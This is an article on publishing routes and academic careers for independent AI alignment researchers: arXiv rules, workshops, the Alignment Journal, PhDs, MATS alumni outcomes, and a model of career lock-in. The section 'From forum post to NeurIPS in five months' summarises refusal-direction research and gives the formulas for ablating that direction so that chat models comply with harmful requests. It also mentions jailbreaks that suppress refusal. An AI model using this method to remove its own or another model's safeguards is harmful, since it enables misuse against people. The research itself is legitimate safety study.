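Submitting to arXiv is free, and an experienced author can do it in about 15 minutes. Newcomers first need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same subject, who vouches for them but doesn't have to referee the paper. For years, arXiv let many people with a university email address skip this step, but in January 2026 it stopped accepting the address alone. A first-time submitter now needs either a personal endorsement or both an institutional address and an earlier arXiv paper in the field as a co-author.

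The change mostly affects new PhD students, because independent researchers usually had no university address and already needed an endorser. Someone in a training program such as MATS can ask a mentor for an endorsement. The mentor will often be a co-author and can submit the paper instead. A self-taught researcher who knows nobody with papers on arXiv will have a harder time finding an endorser.

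Moderators then check the submission's topic and form. In 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda posted a detailed analysis of grokking, in which a neural network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. He submitted a PDF printout of the post to arXiv, which rejected it as a blog post. He also paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, but arXiv rejected that version too, even though one of its moderators had reportedly liked the analysis. Nanda and four co-authors then developed the work into a full paper, which reached arXiv in January 2023 and appeared at ICLR that year.

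Steven Byrnes had a similar experience with his series of posts on the safety of brain-like AI. He hired someone to turn it into a PDF, but arXiv rejected it without saying why, and he then put it on OSF, another public repository. He suspected that arXiv objected to the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or a subject that fell between disciplines.

One machine learning researcher has suggested that a post probably doesn't belong on arXiv if it took less than 300 hours. ArXiv accepted Issa Rice and Manheim's paper, which took about 200 hours at most, including the original post, so the threshold is a better guide to quality than to what moderators will accept. The same researcher recommended using a standard conference template and choosing a suitable category. Technical work on neural networks belongs under machine learning (cs.LG) or language (cs.CL), and conceptual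 pieces usually fit better under computers and society (cs.CY).

Not every post should be turned into a paper. Manheim put a short paper on "dynamic safety envelopes" on arXiv and regretted it after learning that Paul Christiano and others had already gone further. An author can mark an arXiv paper as withdrawn, but the earlier versions stay online.

Conceptual writing has faced a stricter rule on arXiv since 31 October 2025. The computer science section now expects a journal or conference to have accepted a review article or position paper before the author submits it, and it asks for proof. Acceptance at a workshop is generally not enough. arXiv says that it never officially accepted these types of paper, but that moderators let good ones in at their discretion until language models made them so easy to produce that the moderators could no longer keep up.

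The rule doesn't affect proofs, experiments or new methods, and arXiv still takes research into technology's effects on society. But many of the most influential Alignment Forum posts are arguments about how AI could go wrong, agendas for future research or overviews of other people's work. If Issa Rice and Manheim submitted their paper today, a moderator could easily call it a review or a position paper and ask which journal or conference had accepted it.

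Such pieces therefore need to pass peer review before they go on arXiv, not after. ICML and NeurIPS both run tracks for position papers, and acceptance there should meet arXiv's requirement. Philosophers can use PhilArchive, which takes unreviewed work, and OSF is open to almost anyone. A paper on either server can be cited, but fewer machine learning researchers will see it than on arXiv.

### Workshops, conferences and journals

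Workshop papers are usually four to nine pages long, and authors get a decision within a few weeks. A researcher who has never written for referees gets practice, a deadline and a few comments at fairly low risk. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue for alignment research, however, describe workshops as expensive to attend and poor at filtering quality, and note that they provide no formal publication for career progression. Workshops are most useful to authors who already plan to submit a longer version elsewhere.

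Conference reviewers usually expect comparisons with existing methods, results on several models and a thorough account of related work, and a forum post may have none of these. Alignment papers can also go to reviewers who don't know the problem and raise objections the author considers irrelevant.

An independent researcher can miss a conference deadline by registering too late on OpenReview, the website many conferences use for submissions. According to Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions*, a new OpenReview profile with an institutional email address is activated automatically, but one without can take up to two weeks to clear moderation. The deadline for that conference, which suits theoretical work on learning, was 12 October 2026. Authors could submit papers of any length, but reviewers might not read past the first 12 pages, so someone converting a long mathematical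 post would have to move the main result to the front.

Any single submission will most likely be rejected. If a conference accepts a quarter of submissions and a paper has the same chance every time, the paper would need four attempts on average, and 42% of such papers would still not be accepted after three (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). This is only a rough guide, because papers vary a lot in quality and authors improve them between attempts. The deadlines for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS fall about four months apart, so a paper that succeeds on the third attempt has taken around a year from its first submission.

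Journals are often slower, but some have adapted to machine learning. Transactions on Machine Learning Research takes submissions all year. It asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, but doesn't require them to judge the paper's importance. That suits the many good forum posts that carefully analyze a modest question. Papers in the journal are archival and refereed, though a search committee will usually value one less than a NeurIPS paper.

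### From forum post to NeurIPS in five months

One of the fastest well-known cases of forum work becoming a publication involved research on how chat models refuse harmful requests. In December 2023 Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso posted early experiments on a single model. On 27 April 2024, working with a larger team through MATS, they posted a much stronger result on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They had found that refusal in many open chat models depended on a single direction in the model's internal activations.

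They found the direction by subtraction. At a chosen layer and position in the text, they averaged the activation vectors for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

To stop the model from refusing, they removed the part of every activation vector *x* that pointed in this direction, where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one:

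*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

Without that component, the models mostly complied with harmful requests. When the team added *r* to the activations instead, the models refused harmless requests too.

The team presented the post as a preview of a forthcoming paper. The NeurIPS deadline was 22 May, 25 days after the post appeared, and the preprint appeared on arXiv on 17 June. The paper covered 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. It also measured how much the change damaged the models' other abilities and examined how some jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal direction. Two people the team had thanked in the post for advice became co-authors. NeurIPS announced on 25 September, five months after the post appeared, that it had accepted the work as an archival paper, and held the conference in Vancouver that December.

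This is close to the best case, because the team had planned a paper from the start, had experienced mentors and worked on a question that machine learning referees readily understood. They had done much of the work on the paper before they posted anything. Issa Rice, by contrast, turned a finished post into a paper after Manheim pushed for one, so all 89 logged hours came on top of the original work.

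### Reviewing posts where they are

Some researchers wondered whether posts could be reviewed on the forum itself, which would spare authors most of the work of turning them into formal publications. In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to review Alignment Forum posts as thoroughly as a good referee would. They published long reviews of posts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski, and the series seems to have stopped there.

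Researchers who would have been obvious reviewers had doubts about a later proposal to build a review process on LessWrong's annual review. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thought reviewers could fix the problems he saw only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he didn't expect. Someone replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the author's. Shah accepted the logic but still doubted that reviewers would catch much.

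He also explained why good criticism tends to stay private. He already gave authors detailed comments, written for people whose views he knew. Publishing them would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.

Another participant suggested splitting each review into two parts, one on whether the research was worth doing and one on its details. They thought forum discussion supplied plenty of the first and little of the second. Even a well-run system would give an author nothing that a tenure committee recognizes, since the post would still have no publisher and no formal decision, but a letter writer could cite the reviews.

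### The Proceedings of ILIAD

The next attempt borrowed more from academia. The organizers of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, collected papers from its first meeting and arranged reviews, hoping to connect the Alignment Forum with universities. About 120 people attended that meeting, held in Berkeley in August and September 2024. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, reported that the first issue contained nine workshop papers and had taken more than eight months. They called the delay silly and thought two months should be the limit.

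The trouble came partly from the organizers assigning reviews at random. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, often outside their own expertise. The organizers also had little experience of running peer review and had other work to do. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they got enough, and the papers were good overall.

For the second issue, tied to the ODYSSEY conference of August 2025, authors could submit in any format, including the forum's own Markdown, and the editors would typeset papers after acceptance. That would have spared Issa Rice and Manheim the struggle with page margins. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel also promised that Google Scholar would index every accepted paper.

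The editors offered reviewers about $200 for a useful review and double that for an excellent one. They offered one reviewer a further $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a short public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses and whether it is worth reading. The Alignment Journal later put the average cost at about $850 per paper. Authors and reviewers argued less over these abstracts than the editors had feared. Reviewers submitted their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies.

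The Proceedings are non-archival, which lowers the risk of submitting but also limits the credit. A search committee will see a paper in the Proceedings as a workshop paper from a meeting it may not know, although experts have read the paper carefully. An author who wants more credit can develop the paper for a conference or an archival journal.

### The Alignment Journal

The organizers had said they might start an archival journal if the Proceedings went well. Jess Riedel, who co-edited the Proceedings, and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's CSIRO, became managing editors of that journal, *The Alignment Journal*. In an early discussion, the founders expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. By September the journal had begun inviting selected authors to submit, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment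 Journal* that anyone could.

At that point the Alignment Journal's front page listed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. Two had no reviewers yet, one had one of the two reviewers it needed, and the last had two of the three it needed. Researchers can nominate themselves to review any manuscript on the page. An author who submitted in late 2026 would be among the journal's first and would have no record of decision times to go by. The founders eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission, but they don't expect to manage that at first.

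Their main idea for getting there is to pay reviewers properly. The Alignment Journal planned to spend roughly $500 to $2,000 on each review and gave one possible formula:

payment = *m* × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the reviewer abstract

Here *m* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week before the four-week deadline, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early by the person who also wrote the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 per paper and compared that with the $50,000 to $200,000 a typical American research paper costs to produce.

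They also warned that editors might favor their friends when deciding which reviews were excellent, and that other academics might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some potential reviewers, including government employees and foreign students on certain visas, can't accept payment, so the Journal planned to let them direct the money to a charity.

Reviewers stay anonymous while they assess a paper. If the Journal accepts it, their names become public by default, and one of them writes the reviewer abstract, which the front page now calls a review summary. Authors don't have to agree with the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if the editors can't find wording both sides accept.

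In other respects the Journal is conventional, because its founders want universities to recognize it. They planned to get a DOI for each article and a serial number for the Journal. Articles are archival. Authors can expand an earlier workshop or conference paper for the Journal, but they have to add something substantial, such as new theoretical results, and not just proofs they had cut to meet a page limit.

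Each submission must already be available under the authors' names on one of five preprint servers, including arXiv, SSRN and PhilPapers. The Journal makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't permit, such as conceptual essays that arXiv now refuses to post, and asks authors to explain this in a note to the editor. OSF, where Byrnes put his series, is not one of the five.

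### What the Journal leaves out

The Journal's central test is whether a claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem would usually pass, and so would a precise argument or a failed attempt to formalize a concept, if the author can explain why it failed. The Journal also accepts insightful syntheses, even if they contain nothing strictly new. This scope covers a good deal of Alignment Forum theory that has had no natural venue elsewhere.

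It also leaves out much of what alignment researchers produce. The Alignment Journal says editors will normally reject the following without review:

- interpretability results that report what someone found in a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish;
- evaluations of what models can or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance;
- benchmarks, datasets and training techniques that authors judge mainly by performance;
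- attacks and defenses that don't engage with theory;
- agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys without deep synthesis.

For now, the Journal is also unlikely to review work on AI governance, ethics and social effects, human–AI interaction, cognitive science or the practical security of AI systems.

The refusal paper would probably have been hard to publish in the Proceedings, even though it did well at NeurIPS. The same is probably true of the candidate's three preprints if they mainly report safety evaluations. This is partly deliberate. Asked about the journal's scope, Riedel said he generally wanted to avoid papers that good existing journals would take, and gave almost all interpretability as an example. The conference figures support this, since accepted papers on interpretability far outnumber those on agent foundations.

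Evaluations are harder to publish because they go out of date quickly. Governance researchers can turn to policy and law journals, with the usual delays. People who write research agendas and broad arguments about risk have the fewest options. arXiv won't post their essays before peer review, and the Journal requires a strong technical or conceptual contribution, which many of these essays lack. Their best chance is probably a position paper track or a philosophy journal.

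The list of automatic rejections is not absolute. One of the four manuscripts under review in October, "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review", is a kind of survey, but it had still gone out to reviewers. It covers methods for controlling a superintelligent AI and concentrates on their limitations.

### Why a new venue earns credit slowly

Academics have been trying to reform publishing for decades, and new venues often struggle even when people like the idea. *The prestige problem in academia* (2021) cites a 2002 analysis by Parks, which found that everyone involved in academic publishing, including authors, editors, librarians and deans, had powerful reasons to keep the existing system. Almost twenty years later, the five largest publishers controlled more of the market than before.

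Universities reward researchers for publishing in prestigious journals, so researchers send their best work there, which keeps the journals prestigious. *Blueprint for an information revolution* (2021) uses this cycle to explain why open reviewing platforms such as F1000 and PREreview have attracted relatively little support. Researchers may like such a platform and still send their best paper to a prestigious journal, because they will need it to get a job or tenure.

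A new journal can also take years to get an impact factor or be indexed in Scopus. The impact factor for a given year is based on that year's citations to what the journal published in the previous two years. If the Alignment Journal publishes its first papers in 2027, a figure based on two full years could cover 2029 at the earliest and would normally appear in mid-2030. Scopus generally requires two years of publication before it will consider a journal. Computer science departments may not care about either, but a college committee comparing files from several departments might, and so might a university that awards points only for indexed articles.

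Committees may also wonder whether the Alignment Journal will last. Distill, an online journal that published unusually clear explanations of machine learning, had an excellent reputation when its editors stopped publishing in 2021, after about four years. The Alignment Journal has philanthropic funding for its first year. Its founders expect more donors if it earns respect, and they have promised to keep accepted papers online even if it closes.

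The Journal is new, so for now its editorial board is its best source of credibility. The eight senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Andrew Saxe of University College London. A computer scientist on a search committee may recognize one of these names and take the Journal more seriously. The board also includes people from independent alignment organizations, who can judge work that an ordinary machine learning editor might not understand.

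For the next few years, an author may benefit most from the review summary. A signed summary names an expert who has read the paper closely and publicly explained its strengths and weaknesses. If that expert is a senior professor with no other connection to the author, the department could later ask them for an external letter.

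## Routes from independent alignment work into universities

A new journal is little help to someone who wants to move to a university next year. But most routes into universities have lower requirements than the faculty search described earlier, and some are open to people who have never published a refereed paper.

| Route | Degree normally required | Publications expected | How an informal record helps most |
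|---|---|---|---|
| PhD program | Bachelor's, or often a master's in continental Europe | None formally, but strong applicants in machine learning often have some | A mentor's letter, and posts that show how the applicant thinks |
| Research assistant or engineer | Bachelor's or master's | Few or none | Working code with a careful write-up |
| Postdoc or fellowship | Doctorate | Usually a few refereed papers, and more for competitive fellowships | The professor who is hiring can read it |
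| Post in a university AI safety center | Varies, but usually a doctorate for research fellows | Varies with the post | The staff may already know the work |
| Tenure-track post | Doctorate | Several refereed papers in leading venues | Letters and the research statement |

### Missing degrees and missing papers

Most people who come through alignment training programs have no doctorate. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in early to mid 2024, and 72 replied. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of them, a master's for another 40% and a PhD for 20%. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that about 15% of fellows already had a PhD and 20% had no bachelor's degree.

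At least four in five of these researchers therefore couldn't normally get a postdoc or an assistant professorship, even if all their forum posts had been NeurIPS papers.

Researchers without a doctorate also face a longer delay than those without papers, because a doctorate takes at least three years, while a good post can often become a conference paper within about one. Someone with a physics PhD whose only alignment work is forum posts can look for a postdoc now and publish there. A few British universities award PhDs for previously published work, usually to their own graduates or staff. But examiners expect most of that work to have passed peer review, so this route doesn't suit someone who has mainly posts and preprints.

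### PhD admission

PhD applicants usually send transcripts, a statement of purpose and about three recommendation letters, but they don't formally need a publication. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), a LessWrong post for junior safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai warns that machine learning programs have become very competitive. He thinks applicants may struggle to get into a good one without clear evidence of research ability and strong letters from established researchers who have mentored them. One commenter put the acceptance rate at Britain's Centres for Doctoral Training in AI at about 10%.

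A training program can provide both the evidence and the letters, but getting into one may be no easier. Roughly 2,200 people applied to MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 of them, or between 5 and 6%, received offers. The two groups of applicants differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. In MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 21 people said the program had helped them get a mentor's reference, and 30 said it had strengthened their résumé.

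How much a forum post helps a doctoral applicant depends on who decides admissions. In Britain, a supervisor with grant money often chooses the student, and an applicant can email that supervisor a link to a relevant post. Doctoral training centers and many American departments select through a committee, which is likely to rely more on grades and letters. In both cases, applicants can draw on their posts when writing the statement of purpose.

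Professors may also notice when a post leaves out standard checks on its results. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that PhD students learn to compare results with a baseline, repeat experiments with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. In his experience, safety researchers who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring often skip these steps. An applicant who includes them in a forum post addresses one doubt a professor is likely to have.

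Applying takes fairly little time and money. Chughtai estimates a few days to a few weeks of full-time work, plus about $80 per application, and one commenter prepared applications in two weeks and received an offer. The long wait to start is a bigger drawback. Many American deadlines fall in early or mid December for a start the following autumn, so a researcher who misses one in December 2026 can't normally start until autumn 2028.

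### What a PhD costs

A PhD is probably the most common way for independent alignment researchers to return to a university, although nobody seems to have counted how many take it. Most of them need the degree for any later academic post, and universities take new PhD students every year, while a department may go several years without advertising a faculty post in a suitable area. The student also gets a supervisor, colleagues and funding for what Gleave estimates is three to five years, long enough to try two or more ambitious projects. Independent researchers on short grants rarely have that much security.

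PhD stipends are low. The minimum for a student funded by UK Research and Innovation was £20,780 in 2025–26, and NSF's graduate fellowship pays $37,000 a year, though some American departments pay considerably more. Kidd thought that research scientists at FAR.AI, a non-profit, earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though he wasn't sure the figure was current, and that a junior software engineer at a leading AI company might get around $350,000. Someone who leaves a $100,000 job for a $37,000 stipend gives up $315,000 before tax over five years. Gleave says that for a new graduate who hasn't had such a job, living on the stipend feels like getting richer.

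The time a PhD takes may be the larger drawback for people who expect advanced AI soon. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an EA Forum post by someone who quit a German PhD in technical AI safety, gives the length of a PhD as three to seven years, depending on the country. Gleave accepts that a PhD looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years. A commenter replied that less time is lost than it seems if the student works on safety throughout, because PhD students spend most of their time on research anyway. The student would need to find a supervisor who will accept the topic.

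The former student also complains that academics lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that much safety research needs. The student found the work isolating and bad for their mental health, and thought most academic papers had no effect on the world. Much of this also applies to independent researchers, who often work alone and have no university cluster. A PhD compares less favorably with an offer from a good non-profit or an AI company.

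The former student says a PhD ties people down for a long time, while Chughtai says students can leave if something better comes up. But the former student also recommends quitting more often, and both say that a professor needs the degree. A student who wants two years of funding and supervision can therefore leave early and keep most of the benefit, but one who wants to become a professor has to finish. One respondent in the 2024 MATS survey was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic, which may have been a good decision for their research but postponed the degree indefinitely.

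### Research staff posts

Professors also hire research assistants and engineers with grant money, typically for a year or two. A bachelor's or master's degree is usually enough, and few professors expect publications. Gleave notes that research assistants mostly carry out other people's ideas, but that professors are well placed to write strong recommendation letters and usually design these projects to be publishable. A self-taught researcher with twenty forum posts could leave with an academic reference and a refereed paper, which together would help a PhD application more than another twenty posts.

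Code is the most useful part of an informal record here, because the professor needs someone who can run experiments reliably. A tidy repository with a post explaining the results is much like the work the applicant would do in the job. The post also shows how the applicant writes, which matters less but can reassure a professor who expects to write papers with them.

These jobs rarely lead directly to a permanent academic post. The contract ends with the grant, and a research assistant without a doctorate usually can't lead a grant or supervise PhD students. But a year as an assistant lets someone test whether academic work suits them, and it is a much smaller commitment than a PhD.

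### Postdocs and fellowships

A postdoc position requires a doctorate, or at least a thesis about to be examined, but the doctorate can be in another field. Physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have moved into machine learning this way. The professor usually decides who to hire, so a well-argued forum post can help an applicant considerably if it addresses a problem the professor works on. Independent fellowships are harder to get, because a panel compares applicants from many fields and looks more closely at their publication lists.

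Our candidate could apply for a postdoc now. In two years, the three main machine learning conferences would have about six deadlines, enough for her to submit each of her three preprints several times. By then she might have four or five refereed papers, a recent academic reference and a university affiliation, which would make her look much more familiar to a search committee.

She would need to choose the position carefully. One MATS respondent described a postdoc on topics unrelated to alignment, which left alignment research for spare time. Such a postdoc may still produce refereed papers, but they won't support the research agenda she wants to present later.

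### University AI safety centers

Some universities have centers for AI safety or the long-term risks of technology. One of the best known is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. These centers employ research fellows, engineers and program staff, mostly on fixed-term contracts, and research fellows normally need a doctorate. Informal publications probably help an applicant more at these centers than in an ordinary department, because the people hiring may already read the Alignment Forum.

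Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute employed Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who was among LessWrong's most prolific writers on alignment. He also had an Oxford doctorate and refereed papers. The faculty that housed the institute froze hiring in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Jobs at even a well-known center with outside donors therefore depend on the host university.

Some researchers combine a university title with another job. Tim Rudner, listed as an editor of the Alignment Journal in 2026, is chief scientist of the company Vijil and has a "status-only" assistant professorship at the University of Toronto, a type of appointment for people whose main employer is elsewhere. He also has a research fellowship at Cambridge, so forum posts didn't get him the Toronto appointment. But the arrangement could suit an alignment researcher who wants to work with students without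 leaving a non-profit.

### Tenure-track posts

Assistant professorships have the strictest requirements, since search committees expect refereed papers as well as a doctorate. Someone with only a bachelor's degree who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 and then does a two-year postdoc would apply for faculty posts around 2034 and face a tenure decision around 2040. In his January 2026 interview, Kidd took roughly 2033 as his central estimate for artificial general intelligence, so even people with fairly moderate forecasts may see little point in starting.

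### Where MATS alumni go

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programs, but its figures show more clearly whether people stay in AI safety than how many enter universities. In its 2024 survey, 49% of respondents described their work as a job or internship in alignment or control, and 29% said they did alignment research independently. These categories don't identify the employer, so a PhD student with an alignment thesis could reasonably have picked either.

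Some respondents said they had gone to universities. One was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research from the program. Another had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to build a thesis project on an idea from MATS. MATS reported that many respondents were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work. But only 46% of alumni had replied, and those who had left research may have been less likely to answer.

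The same survey found that 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45%, so the overall figure is weak evidence of peer-reviewed work.

The 2025 survey is more useful on that question. MATS received 123 responses and analyzed 106, from its fourth cohort onward. The figures for each cohort imply that 68 people (64%) had published something since the program and 35 (33%) had a paper at a top conference. Respondents from earlier cohorts, who had had more time to publish, were about twice as likely to have a top conference paper. Of the 43 from cohorts 4.0 to 6.1, 20 had one, compared with 15 of the 63 from later cohorts.

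About a third of this group had the kind of publication that academic search committees trust most, as did nearly half of those who had been out of the program longest. That is a better record than the stereotype of alignment researchers who only write forum posts would suggest. However, respondents reported their own publications, and MATS warns that the survey attracted its more engaged and successful alumni. The employer figures are less reliable, because the table shows 83 to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organizations while the summary gives 50 to 80% or more.

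MATS also keeps a publication tracker, which provides a rough check on the survey. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 203 of the 295 fellows it lists for cohorts 5.0 to 8.1 (69%) had at least one publication after the program. The figure for survey respondents from the same cohorts was slightly lower, at 64%, so the survey probably didn't exaggerate publication much. However, the tracker figures are newer, so fellows had more time to publish. The tracker also doesn't separate refereed papers from other publications. For the two most recent cohorts MATS analyzed, the strongest predictor of later publication was the fellow's record before applying, so some alumni with good records had begun building them before they arrived.

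MATS's best-known figure is that 80% of alumni work in AI safety. In his interview, Kidd applied it to all 446 fellows, but a 2026 MATS call for applicants applies it only to those who finished before 2025. Kidd also said that it includes independent researchers with grants. The figure doesn't separate university posts from other jobs.

Nobody appears to track the much larger group that MATS turns down, about 2,000 people in the latest round, though some of them are likely to end up in universities. In comments on the EA Forum, Kidd wrote that the best step for many people rejected from AI safety programs and jobs seemed to be a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job. The former PhD student similarly thought that middle- and high-ranking PhD programs were often easier to get into than safety organizations, so a university may be the fallback for these applicants.

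### People who moved in each direction

Chughtai is one of the clearer cases of someone using safety work to move back toward a university. He applied for PhDs after a safety research program and about a year of technical work, and received several good offers. He had also co-authored an ICML 2023 paper on how small neural networks learn mathematical operations. When he described his applications in 2024, he hadn't decided whether to accept a place.

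Caspar Oesterheld worked at the non-profit now called the Center on Long-Term Risk and wrote about decision theory in reports and on LessWrong. He then began a PhD with Vincent Conitzer, who is now at Carnegie Mellon. Around the same time, Oesterheld published an article on game theory in the peer-reviewed journal *Theory and Decision*, so Conitzer could judge his work on more than informal writing.

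Alex Turner, whose LessWrong textbook reviews impressed a grantmaker in 2019, later became a postdoc at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Many alignment researchers knew him from his forum posts, but by then he also had a conventional academic CV, with a doctorate from Oregon State University and papers at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021.

Jacob Steinhardt wrote LessWrong posts about statistics during his PhD at Stanford and joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019. He had published at the main machine learning conferences and trained at one of the most prestigious universities, so Berkeley would very probably have hired him even if he had never posted on LessWrong. In 2024 he co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

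Daniel Murfet was a lecturer in mathematics at the University of Melbourne, a post that the Alignment Journal, which he helps edit, describes as equivalent to a tenured professorship in the United States. According to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, a non-profit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks develop. The University of Melbourne's *Dr Daniel Murfet* lists articles in refereed journals, including *Advances in Mathematics* in 2016. He would have a much easier time returning to a university than someone who had spent their whole career at Timaeus.

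Others moved out of academia earlier in their careers or while keeping ties to it. Kidd was already running MATS when he finished his physics PhD at the University of Queensland in 2023. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, works on AI safety at OpenAI and is still a professor of mathematics at Toronto.

All four people who moved toward universities had refereed work as well as informal writing, so we can't tell from their careers how far forum posts alone would have taken them. We also can't estimate a success rate, because people rarely list rejections in public biographies, and those who decided not to apply have nothing to list. If a search turned up ten alignment writers with academic positions, they could be ten out of 15 applicants or ten out of 300, a success rate of 67% or 3%. MATS could learn more by asking its alumni which academic positions they had applied for and what happened.

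## Whether a thin peer-reviewed record locks researchers in

Some people in the alignment community worry that researchers who skip peer review early in their careers can't move to a university later. David Manheim apparently raised a similar concern under *Publish or Perish*, that people who never write a refereed paper "can't ever move to more academic outlets". He probably meant journals and conferences, not employers, but the same worry applies to jobs.

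Another commenter wrote that not publishing "disqualifies you from jobs, from funding, from conferences". In this commenter's view, academics assume that an unpublished researcher either lacks basic skills or doesn't respect their field.

In the strongest version of the lock-in argument, someone joins an alignment non-profit at 25 and writes only forum posts, because colleagues read those and nobody asks for more. By 32 they have an excellent reputation among forum readers and almost none elsewhere. They have never responded to peer reviewers, the people who could recommend them mostly work at other non-profits, and their best experiments used models that nobody studies any more. To stand a decent chance at a university, they would have to spend months writing papers their employer doesn't need, so they stay, and leaving gets harder every year.

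### A model of lock-in

A researcher is locked in if they would otherwise move to a university but stay because their lack of a peer-reviewed record makes the move too unlikely to succeed or too great a sacrifice. A small model helps separate this from other reasons for staying.

Suppose a university post is worth *A* to the researcher and staying is worth *S*. Both values include pay, freedom and how interesting the work is. Looking for a post costs *C* in time and effort, and succeeds with probability *p*. If the search fails, the researcher keeps the present job, so searching is worth

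*pA* + (1 − *p*)*S* − *C*

Not searching is worth *S*. Searching therefore pays when

*p*(*A* − *S*) > *C*

With the invented values *A* = 100, *S* = 70 and *C* = 6, the search yields a net 0.5 × 30 − 6 = 9 if the researcher has an even chance of success. If the chance is one in ten, it yields 0.1 × 30 − 6 = −3, and the researcher is better off not applying. The break-even chance is 20%.

Suppose that turning forum posts into refereed papers would raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.5. The search would then be worth 9 instead of −3. Without the papers, the researcher could stay rather than search at a loss of 3, so the gain from converting the posts is 9 rather than 12. Converting them is therefore worthwhile only if the effort counts for less than 9 on the same scale.

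A researcher for whom conversion would take 12 units of effort is locked in. They would accept a university post, and would look for one if they already had the papers, but getting the papers takes more effort than the search is worth. If conversion took 5, the same researcher should write the papers and apply, for a net gain of 4. So a thin record locks someone in only if it is also hard to fix. If *S* is larger than *A*, searching isn't worthwhile however likely it is to succeed, and the researcher already has the job they prefer.

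Manheim's point about skills comes down to the effort of turning a forum post into a paper, which is greater for someone who has never written one. He admitted that he might be underestimating that effort, but thought effective altruists offered plenty of mentoring that could reduce it. Another commenter wondered whether somebody could convert the best forum posts full time, since one specialist would be more efficient than every researcher learning separately. The best-documented conversion took about 150 hours, which is a lot for one paper but little compared with a career. Peer review can then take much longer, though the author can do other work in the meantime.

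The model also shows why a thin record may do the most harm when funding ends. Suppose a grant runs out and *S* falls from 70 to 30. Searching is now worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of success, since 0.1 × 70 − 6 = 1. The researcher applies, but fails nine times out of ten. With refereed papers, the same search would be worth 29.

Converting work into peer-reviewed papers is therefore partly insurance against losing a grant. The papers are worth 9 if the grant continues, and they add 28 to the value of a job search if it ends. If the chance of it ending is 25%, they are worth 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 28 = 13.75 on average, which is more than the 12 given up to produce them, so conversion is worth doing after all. But the researcher has to start well before the money runs out, because referees won't work faster for someone whose grant is ending.

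### Other reasons for staying

Most people who stay in the independent ecosystem could have several reasons for staying, and a thin peer-reviewed record is only one possible reason. The table lists five others and the evidence that would distinguish each from lock-in.

| Reason for staying | In the model | Observation that would separate it from lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | *S* exceeds *A* | The researcher turns down a university post offered on ordinary terms |
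| Pay or computing power | *S* exceeds *A* for one identifiable reason | The researcher would accept the same post with a higher salary or a bigger cluster |
| Subject fit | *p* stays low even with papers | Well-published people on the same topic don't get interviews either |
| No doctorate | *p* is near zero for posts that require one | People with similar papers and a doctorate do get interviews |
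| Scarce posts | *p* stays low even with papers | Applicants with strong refereed records on popular topics fail about as often |

Preference is probably a common reason for a thin peer-reviewed record. Steven Byrnes apparently wrote that his decision not to publish refereed papers about alignment was "not even a close call". His record in alignment is thin because of that choice, not because anyone shut him out.

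Many people with conventional academic training also decide against universities. Kelley's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* reports a Cornell University study of young scientists and engineers. One of the study's co-authors said that many lost interest in the faculty career itself, and that they were not being forced out. If a third of people trained for academic work lose interest in it, many people who chose a non-profit probably never wanted a professorship.

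A survey could check whether alignment researchers are locked in. Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025), in *Matching or Clashing*, used data from 469 scientists to study moves from universities into industry, looking at both the scientists' intentions to leave and firms' efforts to recruit them. A survey on moves in the other direction could ask alignment researchers whether they want a university post and whether a university has ever offered them one. Researchers who decline offers clearly aren't locked in, but those who want to move and apply without success may be.

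The answers would need careful reading, because people often stop wanting what they think they can't have. A researcher who has spent five years telling colleagues that academia is broken may be reluctant to admit they would have liked a job there.

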